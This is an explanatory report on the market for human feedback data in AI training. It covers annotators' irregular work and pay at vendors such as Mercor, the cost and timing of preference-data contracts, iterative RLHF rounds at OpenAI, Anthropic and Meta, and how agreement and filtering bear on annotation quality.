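Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers, most of whom used pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. One, whom he calls Katya, joined a Mercor project to write prompts, ideal answers and rubrics. She enjoyed the work and the pay was good, but Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. On her next project, managers announced new tasks half an hour ahead, and workers rushed to claim them before they ran out.

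A screenwriter named Fowler describes the same pattern in an essay that Longreads (2026) excerpted. Between February and April 2026, Fowler was hired for and then dismissed from seven projects across four platforms. Mercor replied that it tries to give workers as much notice as possible when projects change.

These interviews can't show how common such experiences are, since people with complaints may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But the vendors do not dispute that the work is irregular. A Mercor spokesperson told Dzieza that a project can be extended, paused or ended at any time, and attributed many complaints to workers expecting something like a full-time job. A senior employee at another large vendor said that no company in the industry makes firm promises to its workers, partly because AI developers give vendors little notice.

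Much of the irregularity comes from how developers buy data. A developer that finds its model weak in chemistry orders a batch of data from chemists, then stops to see whether it helped. It may next want only organic chemists, switch to another vendor, or find that it has enough data. The chemists can't know which will happen, and often the vendor can't either.

The best numbers on hours come from lower-paid work. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America union and the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. They earned a median of $15 an hour and were paid for a median of 29 hours a week. About two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% received any pay for time without tasks.

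The union campaigns on behalf of these workers, and 160 responses are few for such a large and varied workforce. Still, the waiting time is useful evidence about supply. These people had already qualified and were at their desks with too little work on those days, so a vendor could have had more hours from them without recruiting anyone.

### The Musen project

A Mercor project for Meta, codenamed Musen, shows how little bargaining power general annotators have. According to Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, more than 5,000 people worked on it at its peak, on tasks that included comparing model outputs. Shortly before the cuts, Mercor had told them to expect work until the end of 2025.

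On 11 November, Mercor told contractors that its Musen project was ending because of changes in scope (Ngo, 2025, *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*). It soon offered them a similar project, Nova, at $16 an hour instead of $21. One contractor who accepted said the tasks were the same. Forbes, which broke the story and spoke to five contractors, also reported the cancellation and the lower-paid offer.

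A Mercor spokesperson called Business Insider's information inaccurate but declined to say which details were wrong. The spokesperson added that the company tells people from the start that the work is temporary. In its email about Nova, Mercor offered a steadier supply of tasks and a higher limit on weekly hours in exchange for the lower rate. A contractor would need to work 31% more hours to earn as much as before, so someone who had worked 30 hours a week on Musen would need a little over 39 on Nova.

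Dzieza reports that thousands of people joined the new project, even though $16 was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. One contractor told Business Insider that they had wanted to boycott Nova but could not afford to. Mercor could still fill a large project with general annotators after cutting pay by 24%, which is strong evidence of a surplus of people for this kind of work. It is not evidence about the supply of physicians or mathematicians, who would have had no reason to take either job.

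### The vendors' case

For a person who already has a job, irregular work can be an advantage. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) describes a children's hospital doctor in San Francisco who spends ten hours a week on this work. Mercor's contractors work remotely and set their own hours. Some work about ten hours a week and others 40 or more, on projects that last weeks or months. Even the Communications Workers of America report that workers value flexible work that is easy to get into.

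The pay is also very good for some. One contractor told Advisor Perspectives that they would never again make as much money as they were making then. In a passage that Longreads reproduces, Dzieza describes meeting a playwright who earned $10,000 a month, but adds that such earnings depend on speed, luck and the right mix of skills. A worker with a high hourly rate still earns little if the work stops after a week.

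Vendors can also assemble a team faster than most developers could on their own. micro1's *Sourcing, vetting, and training experts* says the company immediately checks each new request against a pool of more than 50,000 experts and also advertises on LinkedIn and similar sites. A developer that needs 30 cardiologists for six weeks would struggle to hire them as employees and would have no use for them afterwards.

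This case is strongest for part-time specialists, but relying on them has drawbacks for the developer. A doctor who can spare ten hours a week will not be free to work 30 when a deadline is near. Four such doctors supply the hours of one full-time annotator, but the vendor has to find, test and train four people.

### How a surplus and a shortage can coexist

Finding the right people takes work even when thousands apply. According to Contrary Research, an investment research group, Mercor had evaluated 468,000 applicants by February 2025, using a 20-minute video interview conducted by AI. If every applicant completed one, the interviews took 156,000 hours, or about 75 years of full-time work for a human interviewer. At micro1, the AI interview covers three to five skills and takes 15 to 35 minutes. Engineers then do a coding exercise, all candidates complete a trial task, and a human recruiter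 reads the resulting report.

Automation makes interviews cheap for vendors, so they have little reason to limit the number of applicants. But recognising skill is still difficult. In *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, an October 2025 interview on Conversations with Tyler, Foody said that identifying a good poet was a large part of the challenge. Mercor looks for some agreement among exceptional people about who is doing well, but not so much that unusual judgements disappear.

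Low acceptance rates are therefore hard to interpret. A vendor that accepts 1% of applicants may have found that 99% lack the skill, or it may have had few openings. Katya had already shown that she could do the work, but she applied for dozens of jobs and got three, which Dzieza says is not an unusual ratio.

Confidentiality makes screening more expensive. Contractors usually don't know which developer they are working for, and their agreements forbid them to describe projects except in the broadest terms. So an annotator with two years of experience has trouble proving it to another vendor, which has to test that person like any newcomer. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that the secrecy also keeps annotators from demanding what their experience is worth.

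The pool shrinks further when a task needs specialists. A network of five million people may contain thousands of chemists but only a handful who know a particular class of reaction, speak the required language and are free that month. Vendors' pools also overlap, because workers join several platforms to fill the gaps between projects. Adding up the vendors' figures therefore counts many people more than once, and two vendors that need the same specialist in the same week can't both have them.

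Short contracts make it harder for vendors to keep annotators. An annotator who has learned a project's instructions may take another offer during a pause, and the vendor must train a replacement when work resumes. Vendors protect themselves by recruiting more people than they need. Independent contractors cost almost nothing while they wait, since the vendor owes them no holiday pay, health insurance or unemployment benefits, so vendors keep more of them on call. Each contractor can then expect fewer hours and has another reason to look elsewhere. Workers have filed three class-action suits against Mercor arguing that they are employees. If they win, a large reserve of idle annotators would cost more to keep.

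Pay is the best available check on this account. As the previous section reported, Mercor cut the rate for general work to $16 an hour while recruiters offered some lawyers $400. This fits a surplus of general annotators and a shortage of certain specialists, whereas a general shortage would push rates up everywhere. However, professionals also charge more because their other work pays well.

As models improve, fewer people also have useful skills. Dzieza interviewed a worker with a master's degree in linguistics who had spent a year writing questions that a model couldn't answer and rubrics for grading the answers. Late in 2025 the model began finding the right papers even on obscure theories and Indigenous languages. The linguist went from submitting three or four rubrics a week to at most one, others on the project had the same experience, and the project ended. He had been out of work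 for five months when Dzieza interviewed him, and the openings he saw were for medical experts, human-resources managers and teachers.

### Skills that cost too much to buy

Some people can do the work but earn so much elsewhere that an AI developer may not think their feedback is worth the price. Expert code review is an example. A reviewer decides whether a proposed change to a program is correct, secure and easy for other programmers to maintain. Experienced engineers do this best, and it can take hours on a large program.

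If an engineer charges $110 an hour, the highest platform median for software work in the previous section, and needs two hours to review one change, each usable judgement costs about $413, assuming 50% overhead and an 80% yield. Ten thousand would cost $4.1 million. Paying for hours of an engineer's time per label is very different from what OpenAI and Anthropic were doing in 2022, when they collected comparisons from small teams of contractors and crowd workers.

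Developers have since found a way to reuse an expert's work. Foody distinguishes between examples for a model to learn from and data that measures success, such as a rubric or a unit test (a short program that checks whether other code works as intended). He considers the second kind more valuable because a model can attempt the same problem many times and learn from each score. If the engineer spends ten hours building a task and its tests, the cost at the same rate is about $2,060. Over 1,000 attempts, that is about $2 per score, excluding compute.

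Developers have also become willing to pay more for the original work. Barber and Denain give a figure of $20,000 for a complex software engineering task. Such tasks are rare, but that sum would pay for about 97 hours of this engineer's time on the same assumptions. Foody justifies high rates by arguing that an expert teaches a model something once and the model can then use it with billions of people. By that reasoning, a skill is too expensive only if the improvement's total value to everyone who will use it is less than the cost of the expert's time. Expertise in a popular programming language is easily worth the cost, but expertise in an old language that a few factories still use may not be, even if its last specialists charge no more than anyone else.

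Tests also don't cover everything a reviewer checks. Code can pass every test and still be so confusing that the next programmer breaks it. A rubric may capture some of this, but a judgement about how well a change fits one program is hard to reuse on another, so the developer still has to pay reviewers by the hour for each of these decisions.

The price of each useful piece of feedback will rise further if experts need longer to find mistakes. Foody guessed in October 2025 that within two or three years Cass Sunstein, a leading American legal scholar, might have to test a model for a week to find one. His interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, expected that to happen much sooner. If code reviewers also needed a week to find a single error, 40 hours of searching by the engineer in this example would cost about $8,250.

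## How long does it take to get usable data?

Fifty part-time annotators can judge 10,000 pairs of answers in one to three weeks, but getting from the first call with a vendor to a better model can easily take two or three months. Most of that time is spent agreeing on what to collect, correcting misunderstandings and training on each delivery, so adding annotators saves little time.

### One contract from start to finish

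*Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook, gives the fullest public account of buying comparisons. The buyer first has to find a vendor that will take the job. Vendors prefer customers with large budgets or well-known names, so a newcomer may struggle to get data quickly, even though vendors often discount the first batches to win business. The two sides then sign a contract, but according to Lambert, some vendors have delivered what they owed only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

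The buyer and vendor next agree on the instructions, a long document that sets out priorities and difficult cases. They also have to book the annotators. People who can judge mathematics or programming are in such demand that buyers reserve them weeks ahead. A buyer whose model is running late can't always postpone, because the vendor plans its workforce weeks or months in advance.

The six weeks of deliveries described earlier are typical of a smaller contract, worth about $500,000. The buyer spends the first weeks on calibration, tightening the instructions and, as Lambert says in *Lecture 8*, throwing out much of the work. The buyer hopes to see its model improve by week four or five, and continues training and testing after the last delivery.

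That improvement doesn't always come. *Futures of the data foundry business model*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes a team he was on at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Some time before 2025, the team bought comparisons on a six-week schedule. It had never trained on human preferences before and saw no meaningful gains on its evaluations. The contract kept running, so annotators spent the last weeks judging outputs from models in which the team had little confidence.

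| Stage | Time | Would more annotators shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a vendor and agreeing terms | Depends on the buyer's budget and reputation | No |
| Waiting for specialists | Weeks, for mathematics and programming | Only if the vendor can find more specialists |
| Writing the instructions | Depends on the task | No |
| Calibration | The first of the six weeks | No |
| Labelling in volume | The rest of the six weeks | Yes |
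| Checking, training and testing | After each delivery and again at the end | No |

### The hours of labelling

Ten thousand comparisons at five minutes each take about 833 hours. Fifty annotators, each working 20 hours a week, can finish them in under a week. If three annotators judge every pair, the work grows to 2,500 hours and takes two and a half weeks. If 80% of the comparisons are usable, the same team, still judging every pair three times, needs a little over three weeks to produce 10,000 usable ones.

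The $500,000 contract would buy about 38,000 usable comparisons at the earlier estimate of $13 each. With three annotators per pair, that is about 11,900 hours of labelling, or six weeks of work for 99 people. A vendor with 600 suitable annotators could finish in one week, but the buyer would then receive all the data at once, covering only one version of the model and produced under untested instructions. Spreading the work over six weeks gives the buyer time to correct the instructions and update the model.

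A project that collects data in rounds takes roughly this long:

total weeks = setup + rounds × (labelling hours per round / annotator hours per week + weeks to check, train and revise)

Suppose a team splits the 2,500 hours into five rounds of 500 hours and needs a week after each round to check the data, train on it, test the model and revise the instructions. The table leaves out setup time, and every input is an assumption.

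| Team | Labelling per round | Other work per round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 annotators | 0.5 weeks | 1 week | 7.5 weeks |
| 100 annotators | 0.25 weeks | 1 week | 6.25 weeks |
| 500 annotators | 0.05 weeks | 1 week | 5.25 weeks |
| 50 annotators, faster checking and training | 0.5 weeks | 0.5 weeks | 5 weeks |

Hiring ten times as many annotators saves 2.25 weeks. Halving the time for the other work saves 2.5 weeks and needs no new annotators, though it may need more engineers or chips.

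The team can also save time by having annotators start the next batch while the model trains on the last one, but the annotators will then be judging outputs from a model one version behind. Slow collection also makes research harder. Liu and colleagues tested the components of their data pipeline only on its first round, partly because of the long waits for annotation.

### Why comparisons can't wait

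Comparisons become less useful as the model changes, while demonstrations mostly keep their value, so a late delivery matters more for comparisons. Lambert describes buying demonstrations as less of a time crunch for this reason.

RLHF itself makes preference data go stale faster. As the language model learns to get higher scores from the reward model, its outputs become less like the text the reward model was trained on, so the scores become less reliable.

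OpenAI's researchers dealt with this early on by tying training to the supply of labels. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), they collected new comparisons throughout training and retrained the reward model 19 times. They set a target for the number of labels at each point and paused training if the annotators fell behind:

labels needed = initial labels + (final labels − initial labels) × (1 − (1 − share of training completed)²)

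Under this schedule, annotators must supply three quarters of the additional labels by halfway through training. Fresh comparisons were important for summarising text but not for simpler tasks of adjusting style, so the effect of a labelling delay depends on the task.

### Repeated rounds at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic updated its models about once a week for roughly five weeks while it collected data for an assistant that preceded Claude. Annotators produced 22,000 comparisons on these updated models, about 4,400 a week. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested whether the newer data was better or just added volume by training two models with identical settings on about 44,000 comparisons each. One model's data came entirely from the original assistant, while the other's came in equal parts from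 the original assistant, from answers that an early reward model had picked as the best of several, and from the weekly updated models.

Annotators clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture. The amount of data does not explain this preference, but freshness may not be the only cause, because the newer answers were also better and Bai and colleagues suspect that their annotators improved during the project. Judgements became harder to predict as the answers improved. The final reward model correctly predicted the annotators' choices in 74% of comparisons from the original assistant and 67% of those from the weekly updates.

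Meta did the same on a much larger scale for *Llama 2* (2023). It stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540, after finding that the model's own answers were often as good as the annotators', but continued to collect comparisons for 14 weeks. The weekly batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 and totaled 1.4 million. During this time Meta trained five successive versions of the chat model with RLHF. It gathered new comparisons on the latest model before each round of tuning because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" without them.

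The first six batches contained only 14% of the comparisons, so most of the data arrived after a typical six-week contract would have ended. Batches grew as Meta brought in more annotators and existing ones got faster. If each comparison took one annotator five minutes, the first batch would have needed about 23 people working 20 hours a week, and the last about 1,040. Meta asked for simple prompts at first and harder ones later. As the model improved, a growing share of the pairs of responses were so close that annotators marked the difference as negligible or said they were unsure.

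Old comparisons keep some value. Meta collected new preference data in each of six rounds for Llama 3. It trained the reward model on all the comparisons it had, but used only the latest batches to train the language model with DPO (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

Developers still normally collect data in rounds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in commercial products as an ongoing process that is "rarely a single pass". *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account, covering the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built 15 versions of the model between January 2024 and April 2025, about one a month. Every version after the public launch also went through a seven-day test on users, which more annotators could not have shortened.

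Nie and colleagues measured how quickly a reward model goes out of date. They trained several reward models, each on all the comparisons up to a different date in 2024, and tested them on separate batches. The table gives their accuracy for judgements on finished conversations, where guessing would score 50%.

| Training data up to | 23 September batch | 18 October batch | 18 November batch | 29 December batch |
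|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September reward model's accuracy dropped from 72.5% to 57.2% on a batch dated 25 days later. On annotators' live conversations with the model, it dropped from 60.8% to 50.3%, which is about chance. Nearly all the loss came at the first new batch, and accuracy stayed about the same through December. A delay of a few weeks may reduce accuracy as much as a delay of three months. Adding the new batch to the training data restored accuracy without harming performance on older batches.

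These results overstate the effect of changes in the model if the users' conversations or the annotators also changed between batches. Engagement in social chat may also be an unusually unstable target, and judgements of answers to tax questions might age more slowly. A separate test compared two training runs that started from the same model, one using prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other using prompts from earlier versions. The newer prompts increased active users' engagement by 10.6%, so prompts can become outdated as well as judgements.

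### Why the first instructions fail

The people who write the instructions can't foresee every answer a model will give, and often don't yet know exactly what they want. Ouyang and colleagues changed the InstructGPT instructions partly because they better understood what they wanted to measure. Sometimes the task itself has to change. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI had annotators mark each step of a mathematical solution as good, neutral or bad. In the first phase, annotators could write their own step if every candidate was bad. In the second, the model wrote whole solutions beforehand and annotators stopped at the first bad step.

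Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found a more serious problem in their data on harmful requests. Annotators tried to provoke a bad answer and then chose the more harmful of two outputs. This was a natural way to look for weaknesses, but the roughly 44,000 comparisons it produced contained little about how to handle a harmful request well, such as by explaining what was wrong with it. Some models trained earlier in the project recommended therapy whenever a user expressed the slightest displeasure. The team partly fixed this by training on more helpfulness prompts, and planned to have annotators choose the best answer in future. In early trials of that version, having to provoke harm while rewarding the least harmful output confused some annotators, who often made errors.

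Developers still have trouble explaining tasks. Prolific surveyed 121 people who work directly on AI systems (Bhatia, 2026, *What AI practitioners told us about the real bottleneck in AI development*). The main obstacles they named to working with human contributors were finding people with the right expertise and communicating tasks clearly enough. Prolific has an interest in the first answer because it sells access to contributors with particular expertise, but the second is consistent with the published projects.

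A small pilot limits how much data an ambiguous rule can spoil. If the rule spoils 30% of comparisons, the buyer loses 3,000 in a single order of 10,000, but only 60 in a pilot of 200. With three annotators per comparison and five minutes per judgement, the pilot takes 50 hours of annotator time. Three such pilots would add only 6% to the 2,500 hours of the main order.

A pilot usually reveals common problems but often misses rare ones. If a problem affects a share p of items, a pilot of n items has a 1 − (1 − p)^n chance of including at least one example. A 200-item pilot has a 98% chance of including a problem that affects one item in 50, but only a 33% chance for one in 500. It also can't reveal a flaw that appears only in the trained model, as Anthropic's did. A careful buyer would therefore train a model on the first few thousand comparisons before ordering the rest.

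Small batches may also produce better models when the instructions are sound. *AIPO* (2024) kept the total amount of preference data fixed and varied the number of training rounds. More rounds with less data in each led to better peak performance and more stable training, though the models also learned to give longer answers. The preferences came from AI models, so the experiment shows the benefit of updating the model more often but doesn't account for the delays of human work.

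### Running a pilot

*Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026), which covers Chinese court decisions, states that the pilot stage is meant to test the instructions, not to produce usable data. The standard cycle, which *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) also describes, goes roughly as follows.

1. The researchers write instructions and judge a small set of items themselves.
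2. Several annotators judge the same items without consulting each other.
3. The team measures how often they agree and reads the cases where they don't.
4. The team discusses those cases with the annotators and rewrites any rule that people read in different ways.
5. The annotators judge new items under the revised instructions, and the cycle repeats until the remaining disagreement is acceptable.

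New items matter in the last step because annotators may remember the answers to the old ones. If agreement is low, *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines* recommends fixing the instructions over retraining the annotators. If the instructions stay the same, the next person to join may make the same mistake.

Pilots vary in size. *PLLuM* (2025), which describes a family of Polish language models, had each annotator judge 100 items for which experts had already settled the answers. At five minutes an item, that takes a little over eight hours. Annotators then received individual reports and discussed difficult cases as a group, and only those who agreed with the experts often enough moved on to live work. *MultiProSE* (2025), which presents a collection of Arabic news texts labelled for propaganda and emotion, used a pilot of about 600 texts. It then revised the guidelines and continued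 in batches of about 650, with a quality check after each one. Annotation ran from June to September 2024.

A project shows signs of being ready to grow when agreement between annotators has stopped rising from one round to the next, their questions are about unusual items rather than the rules, and a newcomer can do the task from the written instructions alone. These are better signs than any single agreement rate, since people should agree more often on a fact than on a matter of taste. The time per item should also have settled, because the schedule and budget depend on it. The team should also have run the whole training process on pilot data, even if there is too little data to improve the model.

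Changing the guidelines becomes more expensive once production starts, because judgements made under the old and new rules may contradict each other. Nie and colleagues kept their guidelines as stable as they could, and believe this is why batches from different months worked well together. But when one version of the model began to overuse emojis and engagement suffered, they adjusted the guidelines and the mix of data for later versions.

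### Self-serve platforms, managed vendors and in-house teams

A self-serve platform lets a researcher post a task without negotiating a contract. Sacra's *Self-serve human data accelerates AI*, which draws on an interview with Prolific's chief operating officer, reports that managed services "often take weeks or months", while self-serve customers can launch a task and get answers the same day. Prolific competes with the managed services in this comparison. The same-day claim is plausible for a pilot, since 50 people could complete the 50 hours of work above in an hour each. However, it covers only the time to collect answers, and the buyer still has to write the instructions, screen people and check their work.

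Fast platforms may also need more checking. Bai and colleagues found that Mechanical Turk workers produced data much faster than Upwork workers and supplied about 80% of the total. But the researchers found it easier to encourage very high-quality work on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour instead of by the task. Low yield can also offset some of the speed. At the crowd's 44% yield in the earlier pronoun study, 10,000 usable comparisons would require about 1,900 hours of work instead of 833.

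A managed vendor takes over recruitment and checking, but corrections have to pass through it. SuperAnnotate's *The Data Layer*, a sales page, promises a calibration batch with a quality report, followed by regular deliveries, and says that guideline changes take effect in the following batch. With weekly deliveries, if the buyer finds an error in the first batch while annotators are working on the second, the correction first appears in the third, and two weeks of work contain the error.

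An in-house team can correct a misunderstanding within the hour, and its members can see unreleased models without a new contract. However, it takes time to hire and can't grow and shrink with each project. The *PLLuM* team used both internal and outside annotators. About 40% were internal and handled all the sensitive prompts, while outside contractors worked on neutral ones. In Sacra's *Jemma White, COO of Prolific, on why humans ensure AI safety*, White says that every frontier developer has built an internal pool of annotators or bought a stake in a vendor, yet still uses outside services for wider reach and second opinions. She has an obvious interest in saying so, but Meta's process for its chat characters fits her description. Meta put each finished version on an internal interface where vendors' annotators, its own user researchers and content specialists could all start giving feedback.

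## How good are the judgements, and how can quality be measured?

Two people who compare the same pair of chatbot answers usually agree 60% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% if they guessed. Agreement is an imperfect measure of quality, because careful annotators may disagree when they want different things from an answer or have no firm opinion about it, and a whole team can agree on the same mistake.

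### What makes a judgement good

Each role that Coyne distinguishes needs a different test of quality. The table has four rows because evidence can be about what a community thinks as well as about a fact.

| Annotator's role | A good judgement | Suitable check | Coyne's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the developer's judgement | Matches what the developer would choose | Answers the developer has already settled; agreement between annotators | Should a chatbot sound excited or neutral? |
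| Give evidence about a fact | Is correct | Agreement between qualified annotators | Is the advice on a medicine's dosage right? |
| Give evidence about a community's views | Reflects what the community thinks | How well the sample represents the community | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? |
| Decide on the public's behalf | Expresses the annotator's own view | Whether selection was random or representative | Should a chatbot say who won the 2020 US election, or refuse to answer? |

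Coyne advises against using settled answers or agreement rates to check annotators who represent a community or the public. A developer can still check whether they repeat their own answers on another day.

Many projects mix the roles. For instance, the InstructGPT instruction to look for harmless outputs doesn't specify whose idea of harm to apply, so one annotator may follow what they take to be company policy while another follows their own conscience. Coyne suspects that instructions like these partly explain low agreement between annotators, and recommends collecting a separate judgement on each quality.

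An older experiment, *Safe RLHF* (2023), supports that advice. Annotators agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, and researchers approved more of their work. Separate judgements require the developer to decide how much each quality counts, which annotators otherwise decide implicitly.

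### Agreement rates and kappa

An agreement rate is easy to understand but hard to compare between tasks, because chance produces more agreement on some tasks than on others. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (agreement rate − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if two annotators always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Suppose they agree on 85% of items. If the items are comparisons and each side wins half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.70. If the annotators are flagging harmful outputs and each flags 10% of them, they would both answer "harmless" 81% of the time and both answer "harmful" 1% of the time by chance. Chance agreement is then 82%, so kappa is only 0.17.

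For judgements on a scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. In the quadratic version, a gap of four points counts 16 times as much as a gap of one.

### What agreement implies about accuracy

Suppose every comparison has one right answer, and each annotator finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong:

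agreement rate = p² + (1 − p)²

If two annotators judge independently which of two responses is better, and each is right 75% of the time, they agree only 62.5% of the time. Guessing would produce 50% agreement, so a rate close to chance doesn't necessarily mean that the annotators are inaccurate. Taking a majority vote would improve accuracy here. With three annotators, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), where p is each annotator's accuracy. That comes to 84% when p is 75%, and five annotators raise it to 90%.

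A developer can also work backwards from a published agreement rate, as the table shows for two projects from 2022. Ouyang and colleagues measured agreement within each of their two groups of InstructGPT annotators, while Bai and colleagues compared annotators with Anthropic's researchers.

| Group | Agreement rate | Implied accuracy of one person | Implied accuracy of a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
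| InstructGPT annotators who produced training data | 72.6% | 84% | 93% |
| InstructGPT annotators who produced none | 77.3% | 87% | 95% |
| Anthropic's annotators and researchers | about 63% | 75% | 85% |

The Anthropic row assumes that researchers make as many errors as annotators. If the researchers were always right, the annotators' accuracy would be 63%, and a majority vote of three annotators would be right only 69% of the time. Bai and colleagues called the agreement between researchers and annotators poor. They had selected annotators mainly for how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, expecting good writers to be good judges too.

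Later projects have not found much more agreement. The 16 annotators for *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, all had degrees and had passed a screening test, yet their agreement averaged 67%, ranging from 59.5% to 74.3% across 11 kinds of task. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people rated every item on a scale, and all five gave the same rating on only about a quarter of the items.

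### How filtering raises agreement

Some published agreement figures are far higher. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a weighted kappa of 0.890 for Nvidia's set of about 40,000 comparisons. More than 6,400 people worked on it, with three to five judging each pair on a six-point scale that did not allow ties. Wang and colleagues attribute the result to careful recruitment, quality control and filtering. They kept only the three ratings of each pair that were closest together, and dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than two points.

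When five people rate a pair, that last rule can't remove anything. Ratings of −3 to −1 favour the first answer and ratings of 1 to 3 favour the second, so at least three of any five ratings must be on the same side and within two points of each other, even if the annotators click at random. Suppose the five ratings are −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2. The procedure keeps 1, 2 and 2 and records a clear preference for the second answer, although two of the five annotators preferred the first.

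*Diverging Preferences* (2024), which studied disagreements instead of removing them, reports much lower figures. Weighted kappa was 0.389 for HelpSteer2, an earlier Nvidia dataset, and 0.268 for MultiPref, in which four people judged each pair. In 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators preferred different answers and at least one annotator had more than a slight preference.

Supervision can improve annotation quality. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports that agreement between annotators on helpfulness (weighted kappa) rose during data collection from 0.465 to 0.706, after Nvidia's vendor had at least two people review each annotation. But Nvidia and the vendor excluded about half of the annotations, which roughly doubled the cost of each one kept.

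A kappa calculated after filtering measures agreement only in the data that remains, and is a poor guide to how often two annotators would agree on a new pair. This kind of filtering makes sense for a developer who wants one consistent standard, but it removes some of the views that a developer studying public opinion needs.

### Noise and real disagreement

Label noise is variation that comes from error or inattention. To measure it, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (*Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, 2025) re-examined some of Anthropic's public comparisons by hand and sorted the pairs with low agreement by the cause of the disagreement.

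| Cause of disagreement | Share of low-agreement pairs |
|---|---|
| Annotators set different thresholds for the same criterion | 37% |
| Annotators used different criteria | 29% |
| The question was subjective or lacked context | 28% |
| Both answers were false or irrelevant | 4% |
| The original annotator made a plain mistake | 2% |

One user asked for more places to visit in San Diego. One answer suggested Legoland and the zoo, and the other suggested shopping and craft beer. The better answer depended on the user, and the annotators knew nothing about that person. Another user wanted a program to read books aloud. One answer asked about budget and file format, while the other named some programs straight away, so the choice depended on whether an annotator valued precision or speed.

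The 2% is not an error rate for the whole dataset, because careful readers tend to agree about obvious mistakes, so few of them end up among the pairs with low agreement. But the table suggests that more attentive annotators would not have settled most of these disagreements, though clearer criteria would have settled some.

Ambiguous items and unreliable annotators can both lower agreement in the same project. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) recruited 165 crowd workers in the United States to label texts. Two randomly drawn labels for a text were 14 percentage points more likely to differ on the texts where language models disagreed most than on those where they disagreed least. The crowd workers agreed with the study's other human annotators less often than the language models agreed with those annotators, so the texts don't explain all of the disagreement.

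*Whose Gold?* (2026) finds large disagreements between pools of annotators on individual items, which a ranking of only a few models can hide. Experts disagree too, and *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) studies their disagreement instead of treating it as an error. It cites earlier work showing that majority votes can erase important differences between annotators.

### Do annotators have the preferences they report?

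Disagreement between two annotators may be real if each would give the same answer when asked again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that many annotators would not. They draw on survey research going back to Converse (1964), who found that people's answers to the same political question, asked months apart, were only weakly related. Many respondents apparently had no opinion but answered anyway.

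Ghafouri and colleagues divide judgements into four kinds. A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no real preference. A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot, so it changes with whatever they notice. A measurement artifact results from a fault in the task or from careless reading, and a genuine preference reflects what the person values. To tell these apart, they propose testing whether an annotator answers consistently when an item is repeated, reworded or shown with its answers in a different order. They also propose testing whether the annotator takes a coherent position across related items.

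They applied the repetition test to PRISM, a dataset of ratings that 1,500 people in 75 countries gave to chatbot replies. They found 44 cases in which one person had scored the same reply to the same prompt from the same model at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classified 57% of these as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. One annotator gave a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as either balanced or evasive.

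These percentages cover only the ratings that changed, so they don't show that 57% of PRISM ratings are meaningless. The rate of inconsistency is also unclear. The main text reports inconsistent ratings in 19.9% of 683 pairs of near-identical items, but an appendix applies the same similarity threshold to 43,933 pairs and reports about 55%. PRISM's ratings also come from whole conversations, so some scores may have changed because the earlier conversation was different.

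The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words. An annotator's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave two requests about sabotaging a nuclear reactor ratings of 100 and 0. Most of these judgements were fairly stable, but a substantial minority depended heavily on wording. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and a reader might dispute some of those decisions.

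### Does filtering remove noise or a minority?

The paper's most striking result is that removing inconsistent annotators changes the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. To measure inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each annotator and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / variance expected in random sets of that annotator's ratings

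The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. If inconsistency were pure noise, the two halves should have had similar averages. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that ordinary averaging gives unstable, permissive judgements as much weight as stable, stricter ones.

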